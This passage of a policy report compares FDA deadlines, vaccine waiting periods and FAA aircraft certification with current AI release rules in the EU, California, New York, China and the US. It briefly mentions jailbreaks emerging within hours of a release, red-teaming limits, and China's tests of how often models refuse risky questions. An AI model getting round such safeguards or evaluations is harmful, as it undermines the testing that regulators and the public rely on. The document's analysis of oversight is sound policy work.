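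Cohen and colleagues then estimated how many deaths the extra reports represent. Regulators in the United States and the EU approve about 77 drugs each December, and there are about 1,200 reports for an ordinary drug. An extra 20% is roughly 18,500 reports. About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions, the figure is as high as 9,000.

That estimate is much less certain than the surge itself. Anyone can report an adverse effect, and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused it. Widely used drugs get more reports, although the 20% gap remained after the researchers controlled for US sales. They also couldn't measure what patients gained from having a drug sooner. If regulators are generally too cautious, some haste might save lives, but there is little reason to think the right amount of caution depends on the month.

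There is good evidence that people approve more when a date is close, and moderately good evidence that those approvals are worse. The evidence also suggests that abolishing official deadlines wouldn't be enough, since reviewers set their own. Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. A regulator could limit approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Or it could put drugs approved in a rush into a "holding tank" and review them again in January before they go on sale. The holding tank is a short waiting period that applies only when there is reason to think a decision was hasty. An AI developer could similarly wait an extra week whenever its final sign-off comes within a day or two of a launch date it has already announced.

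### Two months for a reason

In October 2020 the FDA told companies what it would need before authorising a Covid vaccine for emergency use. One condition was that at least half of the participants in the main trial had been followed for two months or more after their final dose.

Krause and Gruber (2020), who worked in the FDA's vaccines office, explained the two-month figure in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects that vaccines plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves time for them to appear and for doctors to investigate them. Early antibody responses peak within about four weeks, so any rapid loss of protection might start to show in the second month.

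Two months was a compromise. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety data for full approval, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of follow-up on how well a vaccine worked. Krause and Gruber acknowledged that new vaccine technologies were a reason to wait longer. They settled on two months because of the pandemic, the long record of side effects from earlier vaccines, and the large benefit the FDA would require.

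Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines, said the agency normally wants safety data on at least 3,000 patients, and that the two-month median made it very likely that at least that many would be more than two months past their last dose. Mezher (2020), in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*, quotes him admitting that the rule was "not perfect", which is why the FDA would keep monitoring vaccines after authorisation. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 people had a given side effect, that would show only that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the agency also wanted at least five severe cases of Covid among placebo recipients. A trial could therefore meet the two-month requirement without having enough severe cases.

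The limits of this approach became clear in April 2021, when American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of the roughly 6.8 million people who had received it developed a rare and dangerous type of blood clot. Their symptoms had begun within two weeks of the injection, so two months was plenty of time to see such a clot. But no trial was large enough to make one likely, so following the same volunteers for a year wouldn't have helped.

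The two-month condition also survived a White House effort to remove it. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led committee of the House of Representatives, reconstructed the dispute from emails and an interview with Stephen Hahn, then the FDA's commissioner. When the FDA sent its draft guidance to the White House in September 2020, it was already clear that the condition would delay any authorisation until after the presidential election on 3 November. White House officials objected to the 60 days, and on 23 September Donald Trump publicly called the guidance "a political move" that the White House might not approve.

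The draft sat there for weeks. On 6 October the FDA published its conditions in an appendix to some briefing papers. It didn't ask for permission, though Hahn had told the White House they were coming. Later that day the president's chief of staff phoned to say the formal guidance was approved. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December.

Several things probably helped. The FDA had a medical reason for the number and set it before anyone knew the trial results. The number was easy to understand, so a cut from 60 days to 40 would have been obvious. Hahn argued that any change would be reported and further reduce confidence in vaccines. The manufacturers had little reason to fight, because they needed the public to trust the product. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, predicted they would go along with the agency for that reason. If the guidance had asked only for "adequate"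 follow-up, officials could have weakened it by quietly reinterpreting the word.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced a scheme that would shorten its review times much further. A company with a "national priority voucher" could expect a decision one to two months after filing a complete application, instead of the usual 10 to 12. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five ways to qualify. Some are medical, such as meeting a large unmet need, while others concern prices and American manufacturing. The agency says its standards for safety and effectiveness haven't changed, and its scientists may extend a review if they need to.

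The review is faster partly because some of the work happens before the clock starts. Companies submit sections of the application early, and reviewers talk to them more often, so a "two-month" review may involve much more than two months of reading. At the end, the review team discusses its recommendation with a panel of senior officials, but the FDA centre responsible for that type of product still makes the decision.

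Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the scheme's timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. In a letter to the agency published by the consumer group CSPI (2026), critics objected that the short reviews endangered patients and that selection had become political. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* found that experts still didn't understand how the agency chose the winners.

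By July 2026 the FDA had listed nine approvals under the scheme. They included gene therapies for sickle cell disease and a form of deafness, and a higher dose of semaglutide, a drug that millions of people already take. None of the first four approvals was for what the agency calls a new molecular entity, and a two-month deadline is much easier to meet when the drug is already familiar.

The scheme appears to have stopped. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers, none awarded since Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched the scheme, left in May. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, describes it as quietly shelved, but the health department maintains that the pilot is continuing.

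Nobody can yet tell whether the faster reviews were worse, because severe problems with a drug often take years to emerge and nine approvals are too few to show much. If these drugs had the 15% rate of severe problems that Carpenter's team found in drugs approved near deadlines, there would still be a 23% chance that none of the nine ever had one. At the 5% rate of the other drugs, the chance would be 63%. A clean record in 2030 would therefore be weak evidence that the vouchers were safe.

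A less dramatic way to speed up reviews is to employ more reviewers, which the fees of 1992 were meant to fund. But the FDA had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November 2026 and was still recovering from a mass departure of staff the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). When an agency shortens its deadlines while losing staff, it has to compromise on something else, and the studies of deadlines suggest that this may be the quality of its decisions.

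### Would the same system work for AI?

Carpenter, who wrote the deadline studies, has also considered whether governments could regulate AI in this way. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must run tests before taking some further step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The regulator's power to refuse makes the testing worthwhile. A regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would gather for itself, so the firm tests more, and in the way the regulator prefers. Most of the cost comes from the tests, and comparatively little from the regulator's decision.

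A drug company that misleads the FDA about one drug can also expect a harder time with the next. This incentive should carry over well to AI, since there are only a handful of leading developers and each releases several models a year. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies obey because they can't sell anything without approval, while large technology firms can treat fines as a budget item.

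The comparison is weaker for the product itself. The molecule tested in a drug trial is the same one sold in the pharmacy, so researchers can combine the experience of thousands of patients. Developers often change a model after testing it, and customers can change it again by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators would have to decide which of these changes create a new product that needs approval. Reviewing every small update would overwhelm the regulator, but exempting them all would let developers get a weak version approved and then improve it.

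Drug regulators also know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, so doctors have spent decades learning how to detect liver damage, how often it occurs and what it leads to. They have also learned when they can rely on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. AI benchmark scores are a similar stand-in, but nobody has comparable evidence connecting them to real harm. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices because their designers hadn't imagined one.

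For a waiting period, the most important difference between vaccines and AI models is timing. The FDA could justify two months because it had a long record of when vaccine injuries begin. AI has no equivalent record, so a 60-day wait for models today would lack that justification. A jailbreak may turn up within hours of a release, while some failures of long-running agents appear only after weeks of work. More computers can shorten some of this testing, but they can't speed up an immune response.

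Developers could start building such a record by noting, for every serious fault, how long the model had been in use, and by how many people, before someone noticed it. If nine out of ten serious faults had surfaced within 40 days of internal use, developers would have a reason to wait 40 days at that stage, and they could tell when the number needed changing. The figures would have to cover the amount of use as well as the number of days, just as trial statisticians track information as well as calendar time, and they would go out of date as models changed.

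An unapproved drug is also less dangerous to store than an unreleased AI model, because nobody is likely to steal and use it. A model can do damage through theft or internal use before anyone applies to release it, so Carpenter and Ezell ask whether certain training runs should require prior approval. Drug law has a precedent for earlier review. After thalidomide, Congress extended oversight to clinical trials, and a company now waits 30 days before giving an experimental drug to its first volunteer. The trial can then go ahead unless the regulator objects, a default that suits drugs because a small trial can do only limited harm. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a short review before internal deployment, but the same default would suit a model only if its developer could limit the harm in a similar way, for instance by keeping the model isolated.

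Enforcement would be harder too. Drug trials take place in hospitals, with outside doctors and statisticians who know about them. An AI company can test a model, or skip a test, without anyone outside noticing. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could at least detect large training runs by the computing power they need. Checking that a company keeps its promises after release is difficult even for drugs. In one study they cite, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies five years after the FDA approved their drugs. This suggests that companies allowed to release an AI model now and finish testing it later might often fail to finish.

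Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, but that governments could create them gradually by learning from lighter rules, such as requirements to report tests and incidents. The FDA developed in much the same way. In 1906 the federal government could only remove bad drugs from the market. It gained the power to review them beforehand in 1938, and to demand proof that they worked in 1962. Congress granted both powers because of disasters that the previous system had failed to prevent or had only narrowly avoided. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that learning from disasters has a limit, because the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

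## How do aviation regulators use hours, dates and criteria?

Unlike the FDA, which sets itself a deadline for each drug review, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no standard deadline for approving a new airliner design and imposes no minimum wait. It issues a type certificate, its approval of a design, once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets every requirement on an agreed list. Hours and dates matter only at particular points in this process, and the FAA has changed some of them after seeing how well they worked.

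### A list of requirements

Boeing applied for a type certificate for the 777, a large twin-engine airliner, on 18 June 1990. The first step was to settle which rules applied. Most came from the standing regulations for large aircraft, including changes up to a stated amendment. When a design has a novel feature that those regulations don't cover, the FAA asks for public comments and then writes "special conditions" for it.

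The manufacturer then proposes a way to show that the design meets each requirement, and the FAA has to agree to it. The method might be a calculation supported by bending a real wing until it breaks, or a simulator session with pilots to test a cockpit warning. Two manufacturers can use different methods for the same requirement. Needing the FAA's agreement makes it harder for a company to pick a flattering test once it knows how the design performs.

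The 777 got its certificate in April 1995, nearly five years after Boeing applied, but no rule required it to take that long. An application for a large aircraft normally expires after five years, and a delay never leads to automatic approval. If the manufacturer needs more time, it generally has to meet newer rules as well, so a delay can raise the standard.

### What 300 hours of flying can show

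Before certification, the manufacturer also has to fly the aircraft for at least 300 hours if it has a type of turbine engine not previously used in a certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The flights must provide "reasonable assurance" that the aircraft and its equipment are reliable and function properly. ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair firms, reproduces this rule in its training material. UK CAA's *21.A.35 Flight Tests* sets the same two minimums for the UK.

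These are effort criteria because they count hours flown, not days. A manufacturer could fly 300 hours in 50 days at six hours a day, or faster with several aircraft. But Sassofia (2023), a training firm, quotes European guidance that a substantial share of the flying should be on one aircraft that is very close to the final design and flown on a continuous schedule, as if it were already in service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the manufacturer to stop test flights if testers find a defect that could make further results meaningless or further flights too dangerous, and not to resume until it corrects the defect.

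Engineers can only analyse the failures they have thought of. Flying a complete aircraft day after day can reveal others, such as two systems that interfere with each other or a maintenance instruction that mechanics misread.

The flights are too short to measure reliability directly. By the rule of three, 300 hours without a failure shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 100 hours. Suppose a good engine shuts down in flight once in 50,000 hours. A twin-engine aircraft accumulates 600 engine hours in 300 hours of flying, so the chance of a shutdown is only 1.2%. If the engine has a serious design fault and shuts down once in 500 hours, the chance is 70%. A shutdown during the test is therefore strong evidence of a bad design, though completing the test without one is only weak evidence that the design is good.

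eCFR's *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* requires airlines to complete at least 100 hours of proving flights, on top of the certification tests, before a new type of aircraft carries passengers. People who build their own aircraft have traditionally had to fly them for 25 or 40 hours before leaving the test phase. FAA's *AC 90-89C* now offers them the option of completing a list of tasks instead, which the agency considers at least as safe as the hourly minimum.

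### Years of service before crossing an ocean

The FAA made a much bigger change of this kind for twin-engine airliners. A long-standing rule kept them within an hour's flight of an airport in case an engine failed, which ruled out many ocean routes. In 1985 the FAA began approving flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes, provided both the aircraft and the airline had a good enough record. These flights are known as ETOPS, short for extended-range twin-engine operations.

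| Approval | Service normally needed first | Limit on engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 250,000 engine hours across the world fleet | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | At least a year of reliable 120-minute flights | 0.02 |
| 180 minutes for a new 777 | None, but a set programme of design and tests | No numerical limit |

The limits in the last column can be used to estimate the chance of losing both engines. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of two engines stops in a given hour is about 4 in 100,000. The chance that the other then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 6 in 100,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is the product, about 2.4 in a billion for each hour of flight. They won't be independent if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines, so the FAA also restricts how airlines maintain the two.

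If a fleet had no more than one shutdown in 250,000 engine hours, the FAA could be 95% confident that its true rate was below the stricter limit of 0.02. How long a fleet took to reach 250,000 hours depended on sales. A twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day adds 7,300 engine hours a year, so a fleet of 34 would take about a year.

The existing policy was a serious commercial problem for Boeing. The 777 had the range to cross oceans, but its first buyers would have had to wait for the fleet to build up a service record and then fly 120-minute routes for a year. Airbus's competing A340 had four engines, so airlines could use it on ocean routes immediately. Boeing therefore asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180-minute routes from its first day in service.

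### Replacing service with tests

The FAA agreed that this was possible, and set out its terms in FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994). There were five elements, and none was enough by itself:

1. Boeing had to design the engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns. Earlier rules had only required that an aircraft could land safely after one.
2. It had to go through the problems of its earlier aircraft and show how the new design avoided them.
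3. It had to test whether those fixes worked. For each engine type, one engine had to complete 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, and one aircraft had to make 1,000 flights simulating airline service.
4. Failures during the flights had to be of the same kind, and about as frequent, as on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
5. Boeing had to report and fix any problem that might endanger a long flight. The reporting would continue for at least the first 250,000 engine hours of airline service.

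The FAA chose 3,000 flights because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared by then. When Rolls-Royce completed the test with its engine for the 777, Flight International equated it to almost four years of airline service. Boeing also deliberately flew eight three-hour diversions on one engine, the rare situation that the rule was about. Those 24 hours matched the diversion time its 767 had built up in five years of ETOPS flights.

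Two of the seven parties that commented on the draft opposed 180-minute approval without any airline service. One proposed approving 120 minutes at first, and 180 only after 20,000 engine hours for engines derived from older ones or 50,000 for new ones. Another pointed out that no test programme could demonstrate such low shutdown rates statistically. The FAA agreed, so it refused to include a numerical limit. A shutdown rate can be very misleading in a small fleet. Four months after the Airbus A320 entered service, its rate was seven times the 180-minute limit, but it had only two shutdowns in its first two years.

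The FAA also rejected a proposal to require Boeing to bring every reported problem under control within 30 days. It argued that a severe problem might need a faster response and a minor one could take longer, so a board of its own specialists would set each deadline. The board also had to decide whether the 777 had met the conditions as a whole, which left a lot to its judgement.

Pilots were suspicious too. Bob Reich, a United Airlines first officer who followed the issue for the pilots' union, called early approval a marketing ploy, but about two weeks later he wrote that Boeing's attempt would lead to more thorough certification and a far better aircraft. European regulators compromised. The aviation journalist Guy Norris reported that they would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and wanted 50,000 engine hours of acceptable service before approving the General Electric-powered version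 for 180 minutes.

The FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines on 30 May 1995, just before its first passenger flights. For the first few months, United voluntarily kept its flights within 120 minutes of a diversion airport to reassure its pilots. FAA staff spent about 120,000 hours on the 777, roughly three times as many as on any earlier aircraft.

The General Electric version took much longer. It was originally due for approval in September 1995, FlightGlobal reported, but a series of incidents and modifications delayed the test flights. They began on 30 March 1996, one day after the FAA gave permission, and the engine maker expected to complete all 1,000 in about 130 days, according to FlightGlobal. Approval came that October, over a year late. A fixed date would have put the FAA under pressure to accept an engine that wasn't ready.

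### How well did the tests work?

In the Federal Register (2003), the FAA reviewed what had happened since. None of the three engine types had a shutdown on the 777 in its first year of service. Their highest 12-month average shutdown rates were 0.016, 0.018 and 0.021 per 1,000 hours. Only the last exceeded the 0.02 limit, and it did so for one month.

But the tests had missed several faults. The FAA lists 24 incidents between 1995 and 1998, eight marked as in-flight shutdowns. The causes included a failed bearing, a cracked gearbox, and a plastic shipping cap left in an oil line. If all 24 incidents had led to shutdowns, the shutdown rates would have been much higher.

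Engineers had seen early signs of some of these faults when they took the engines apart after the 3,000 simulated flights. They noted parts in unusual condition but classed them as minor deviations, and some of those conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. The FAA concluded that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early engine faults. Its original conditions had specified the number of simulated flights but hadn't required anyone to take the engine apart afterwards.

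The FAA had required 1,000 flights because most engine shutdowns happen during take-off and climb, but only 91 of those flights lasted two hours or more. A short flight can't show whether trapped water will freeze and block something after hours in the cold. In 2003 the FAA replaced this requirement with long flights to a variety of airports in a range of weather, including diversions on one engine. It also required a complete inspection after the engine test. The Federal Register's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) made early approval part of the permanent regulations.

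Boeing's next-generation 737 went through the 3,000-flight engine test but not the 1,000 flights, and the FAA agreed to accept 15,000 engine hours of airline service instead of 250,000. The fleet reached 15,000 hours in April 1998 without a shutdown. The first shutdown happened on 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, and there were five more by the end of July. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 hours, well above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute approval. Approval came only after the fleet had flown more than 300,000 engine hours, about a year after it entered service.

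With no shutdowns in 15,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.2 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, four times what the FAA allowed. An engine with a true rate of 0.085 would have a 28% chance of completing those hours without a shutdown. The shortened service period was therefore too short to confirm that the engine met the standard. The FAA likewise said that a lack of significant failures in tests "does not in itself assure" a suitable design.

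The regulator still thought early approval was sound, because the reporting system had identified the 737's problems quickly enough for the regulator to order repairs or withdraw permission. Its confidence in the 777 thus depended partly on reporting after approval. Tests had replaced the waiting period, but Boeing still had to monitor the aircraft for as many engine hours as the old rule had required.

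### Five years of certification for the 737 MAX

In January 2012, Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, an updated version of its best-selling aircraft. The FAA certified the first model in March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

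*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the September 2020 final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, describes intense pressure on Boeing to cut costs and keep to schedule. Airbus was already selling a more efficient competitor. Boeing kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and managers cut thousands of hours of planned work on simulators and test support. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so it had a strong reason to play down what was new about the aircraft.

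The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey wasn't only about the MAX, so it doesn't show that a particular approval was wrong. The evidence about MCAS is more direct. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an unexpected activation within four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the FAA that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had described the result as catastrophic.

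A longer minimum wait would probably not have helped, since certification had already taken five years. The committee's evidence suggests that Boeing had the information it needed and didn't act on it. A requirement to report every failed simulator test would have been more useful, if the FAA had then questioned the four-second assumption.

### No date for the return to service

After the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, Boeing repeatedly predicted when it would fly again. The FAA refused to set a date. In December 2019 the head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, told Boeing's chief executive that the company's schedule was unrealistic and expressed concern that its public statements might look like an attempt to force the agency to move faster.

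In August 2020 the FAA published draft conditions for returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service, for public comment, and it issued the final version on 18 November. Airlines had to install new flight-control software, which compares readings from two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act. They also had to make sure the warning for disagreeing sensors worked, separate some wiring, test the sensors, and fly each aircraft without passengers before using it again. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator.

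The MAX had been grounded for 20 months. Anyone could read the conditions for its return, and airlines could check them off for each aircraft. Outsiders can't do as much with any of the AI pauses of 2026. It helped that investigators knew fairly precisely what had caused the crashes. An AI developer whose model misbehaves usually can't trace the problem to one faulty sensor or fix it by rewriting one function.

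### A cut-off that moved

In December 2020 Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification. One provision required any new airliner that the FAA certified after 27 December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots see which of several warnings matters most. Congress expected Boeing to finish the remaining MAX models, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, before that date.

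Missing the date would have meant redesigning the cockpit, and in July 2022 Boeing's chief executive said the company might have to cancel the MAX 10. Boeing didn't finish in time, but that December Congress waived the requirement for both models. In return, Boeing had to add an improved system for measuring the aircraft's angle to the airflow, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

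The cut-off was meant to spare designs that were nearly complete, but it gave Boeing and its customers a reason to press for approval by a particular day. Congress took that pressure off the FAA when it removed the cut-off, but it also allowed two more aircraft models with an older alerting system. This was better than simply extending the date, because the MAX also got some specific safety improvements.

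ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) lists the changes the FAA required during the extra time, including a redesign of the engine anti-ice system to stop it overheating. Boeing had asked for a temporary exemption so that it could deliver the MAX 7 before fixing the system, but withdrew the request in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight.

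The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, according to Shepardson and Catchpole (2026) in *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker*. Boeing had expected approval before the end of 2022. The programme included 441 test flights and 686 hours of testing, according to Corry (2026) in *EIGHT years later*. Those hours add up to less than 29 days in eight years, so most of the time went on redesign and review.

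The FAA then certified the MAX 10 on 20 October after nearly 1,000 test flights and more than 2,000 flight hours, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). The approval set two new deadlines for making a known improvement. Newly certificated 737s must have the improved warnings and sensors from October 2027, and airlines have until October 2029 to update the MAX aircraft they already fly. If an airline misses the second deadline, its aircraft no longer comply.

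### What aviation has that AI lacks

Aviation regulators broadly agree on how safe an aircraft has to be. European guidance explains the usual target. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That sets a limit of one in 10 million hours for all systems together. The guidance then assumes that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divides the limit equally among them, so the target for each is one in a billion hours. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot confirm such a low rate. Still, engineers have a target to design to, and AI developers have no comparable figure for how often a model may help someone build a weapon.

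The first step in that calculation requires a long record of accidents and hours flown. The FAA used the same kind of record, which showed when earlier engines had failed, to set the number of simulated flights at 3,000. AI developers don't have such a record yet.

Engineers can also predict fairly well how a new engine will behave from its design. The FAA found that calculations had generally underestimated how reliable parts would eventually become, and that most early problems came from basic design or manufacturing faults that thorough tests could have revealed. It acknowledged that experience with older engine models becomes less relevant as designs diverge. AI developers can't calculate a neural network's behavior from its weights, and a new model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. The MCAS analysis failed in a similar way, because it depended on predicting how people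 would react to something new.

Aircraft enter service slowly. The FAA noticed that Boeing had time to correct faults in the 777 as they appeared because the fleet was small, while the 737 fleet grew so fast that new problems appeared before engineers had fixed the old ones. An AI developer can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people on its first day. A developer that relies on monitoring after release to make up for short testing has to detect and fix faults much faster than Boeing did, or start with far fewer users.

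## What waiting periods and release conditions do AI rules now set?

No government checks AI models against an agreed list of safety requirements before release, the way the FAA checks airliners. The European Union, California and New York mostly require developers to document their own tests. China holds services back until they meet numerical standards, but these mainly concern banned content. U.S. federal officials restricted two companies' models in June 2026 without publishing a standard. None of these governments has set a minimum wait like the 60 to 90 days proposed in November 2026.

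### The EU's report on launch day

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The notice doesn't start a review that has to finish before release.

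The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't set a required score or amount of testing. Developers can turn to the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 for that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. A developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

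Signatories must define in advance how much risk they will accept, and they may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. This is an exit criterion, but each company sets its own risk limit and decides whether a model meets it.

The developer must also give a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office already has an interim version and accepts that the developer is acting in good faith. The AI Office doesn't have to approve anything first, so a developer could send the report and launch the model on the same day. By contrast, the American drug law of 1938 gave officials 60 days to object before sales began.

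The Code comes closest to setting a fixed minimum time in an appendix on how long evaluators should have. In a passage miclchen quotes, it describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". This is a guideline for the testing window, and a developer can argue that a particular test needs less time. It isn't a waiting period, because the 20 days can run while the developer is still changing the model.

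Signatories normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second applies if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but they then have to account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. The first exception spares minor updates a full review, but whether it applies depends largely on how convincingly the developer can show that the two models are alike.

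Outside evaluators have arrived at the same figure. AEF-1, a non-binding 2025 standard for third-party AI testing conditions, describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, each about 15% of that time. Both models came out after the EU's rules began to apply. Neither case proves a breach of the Code, since other evaluators or the companies' own staff may have had longer.

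The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

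A recall would achieve little for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, which is where a review before release would matter most.

### California and New York ask for publication

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure, and sets further requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

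A company could truthfully report that it had used no outside evaluators and launch the same day. It could also report a worrying result and still launch. Under SB 53, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a company makes false statements or breaks its own published safety framework. The framework's criteria therefore have some legal weight in California, although the company can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

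New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and, as *Beware delaying public deployment* notes, contains the same reporting requirements. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also had an exit criterion, though a vague one, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments with the legislature that removed this prohibition, among other provisions, and brought the act close to California's.

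*Beware delaying public deployment* lists the EU and state laws among the rules that might delay public release while companies keep using their models internally. That worry is fair for rules tied to a launch, but a report that a company can publish on launch day shouldn't delay release by much. SB 53 also provides some oversight of internal use, by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. This is similar to the regular reporting that Greenblatt favors over release requirements, and it leaves the same gap between reports.

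### China's pass rates

China comes closest to a licence with a numerical test. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has needed to file it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A technical standard published in 2024, and since turned into a national one, sets out what the company has to show:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
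|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The third and fourth tests complement each other because a model that refuses everything could pass the third but would fail the fourth. Western frameworks have no criteria this definite for judging safeguards.

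The pass marks are lenient, since a model can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. The sample is also small enough that luck can decide whether a model near the pass mark succeeds. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 89% has about a 17% chance of scoring 90% or better on 1,000 questions.

The questions' coverage is a bigger limitation. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that undermines state power or "socialist core values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. A model could pass with a high score and still be able to break into a power company's network. The filing also applies only to services offered to the public, so it does not restrict what a developer does with a model internally.

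In China, companies carry out the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it, and officials then run their own tests. The criteria are precise, but the rules set no deadline for the officials' review. In practice, companies can expect it to take several months, but they can't predict exactly how long. If officials don't reach a decision, the service stays off the market.

### Washington's offer of 30 days

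The United States began 2026 with no federal rule on releasing models. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, some officials talked publicly about an "FDA for AI". Tech Policy Press reports that a draft executive order in May would have let developers give the government access to their models for up to 90 days. The final order cut the maximum to 30 days. Both versions ruled out a mandatory licence.

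Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control.

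Under the order, developers could give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so one day would also fit the wording. The period counts back from a date the company chooses. Public release could come much later, although news reports often described the 30 days as a review before public release. Nothing in the order requires officials to reach a decision by the end of the period, or stops the company from releasing the model if they object.

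### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

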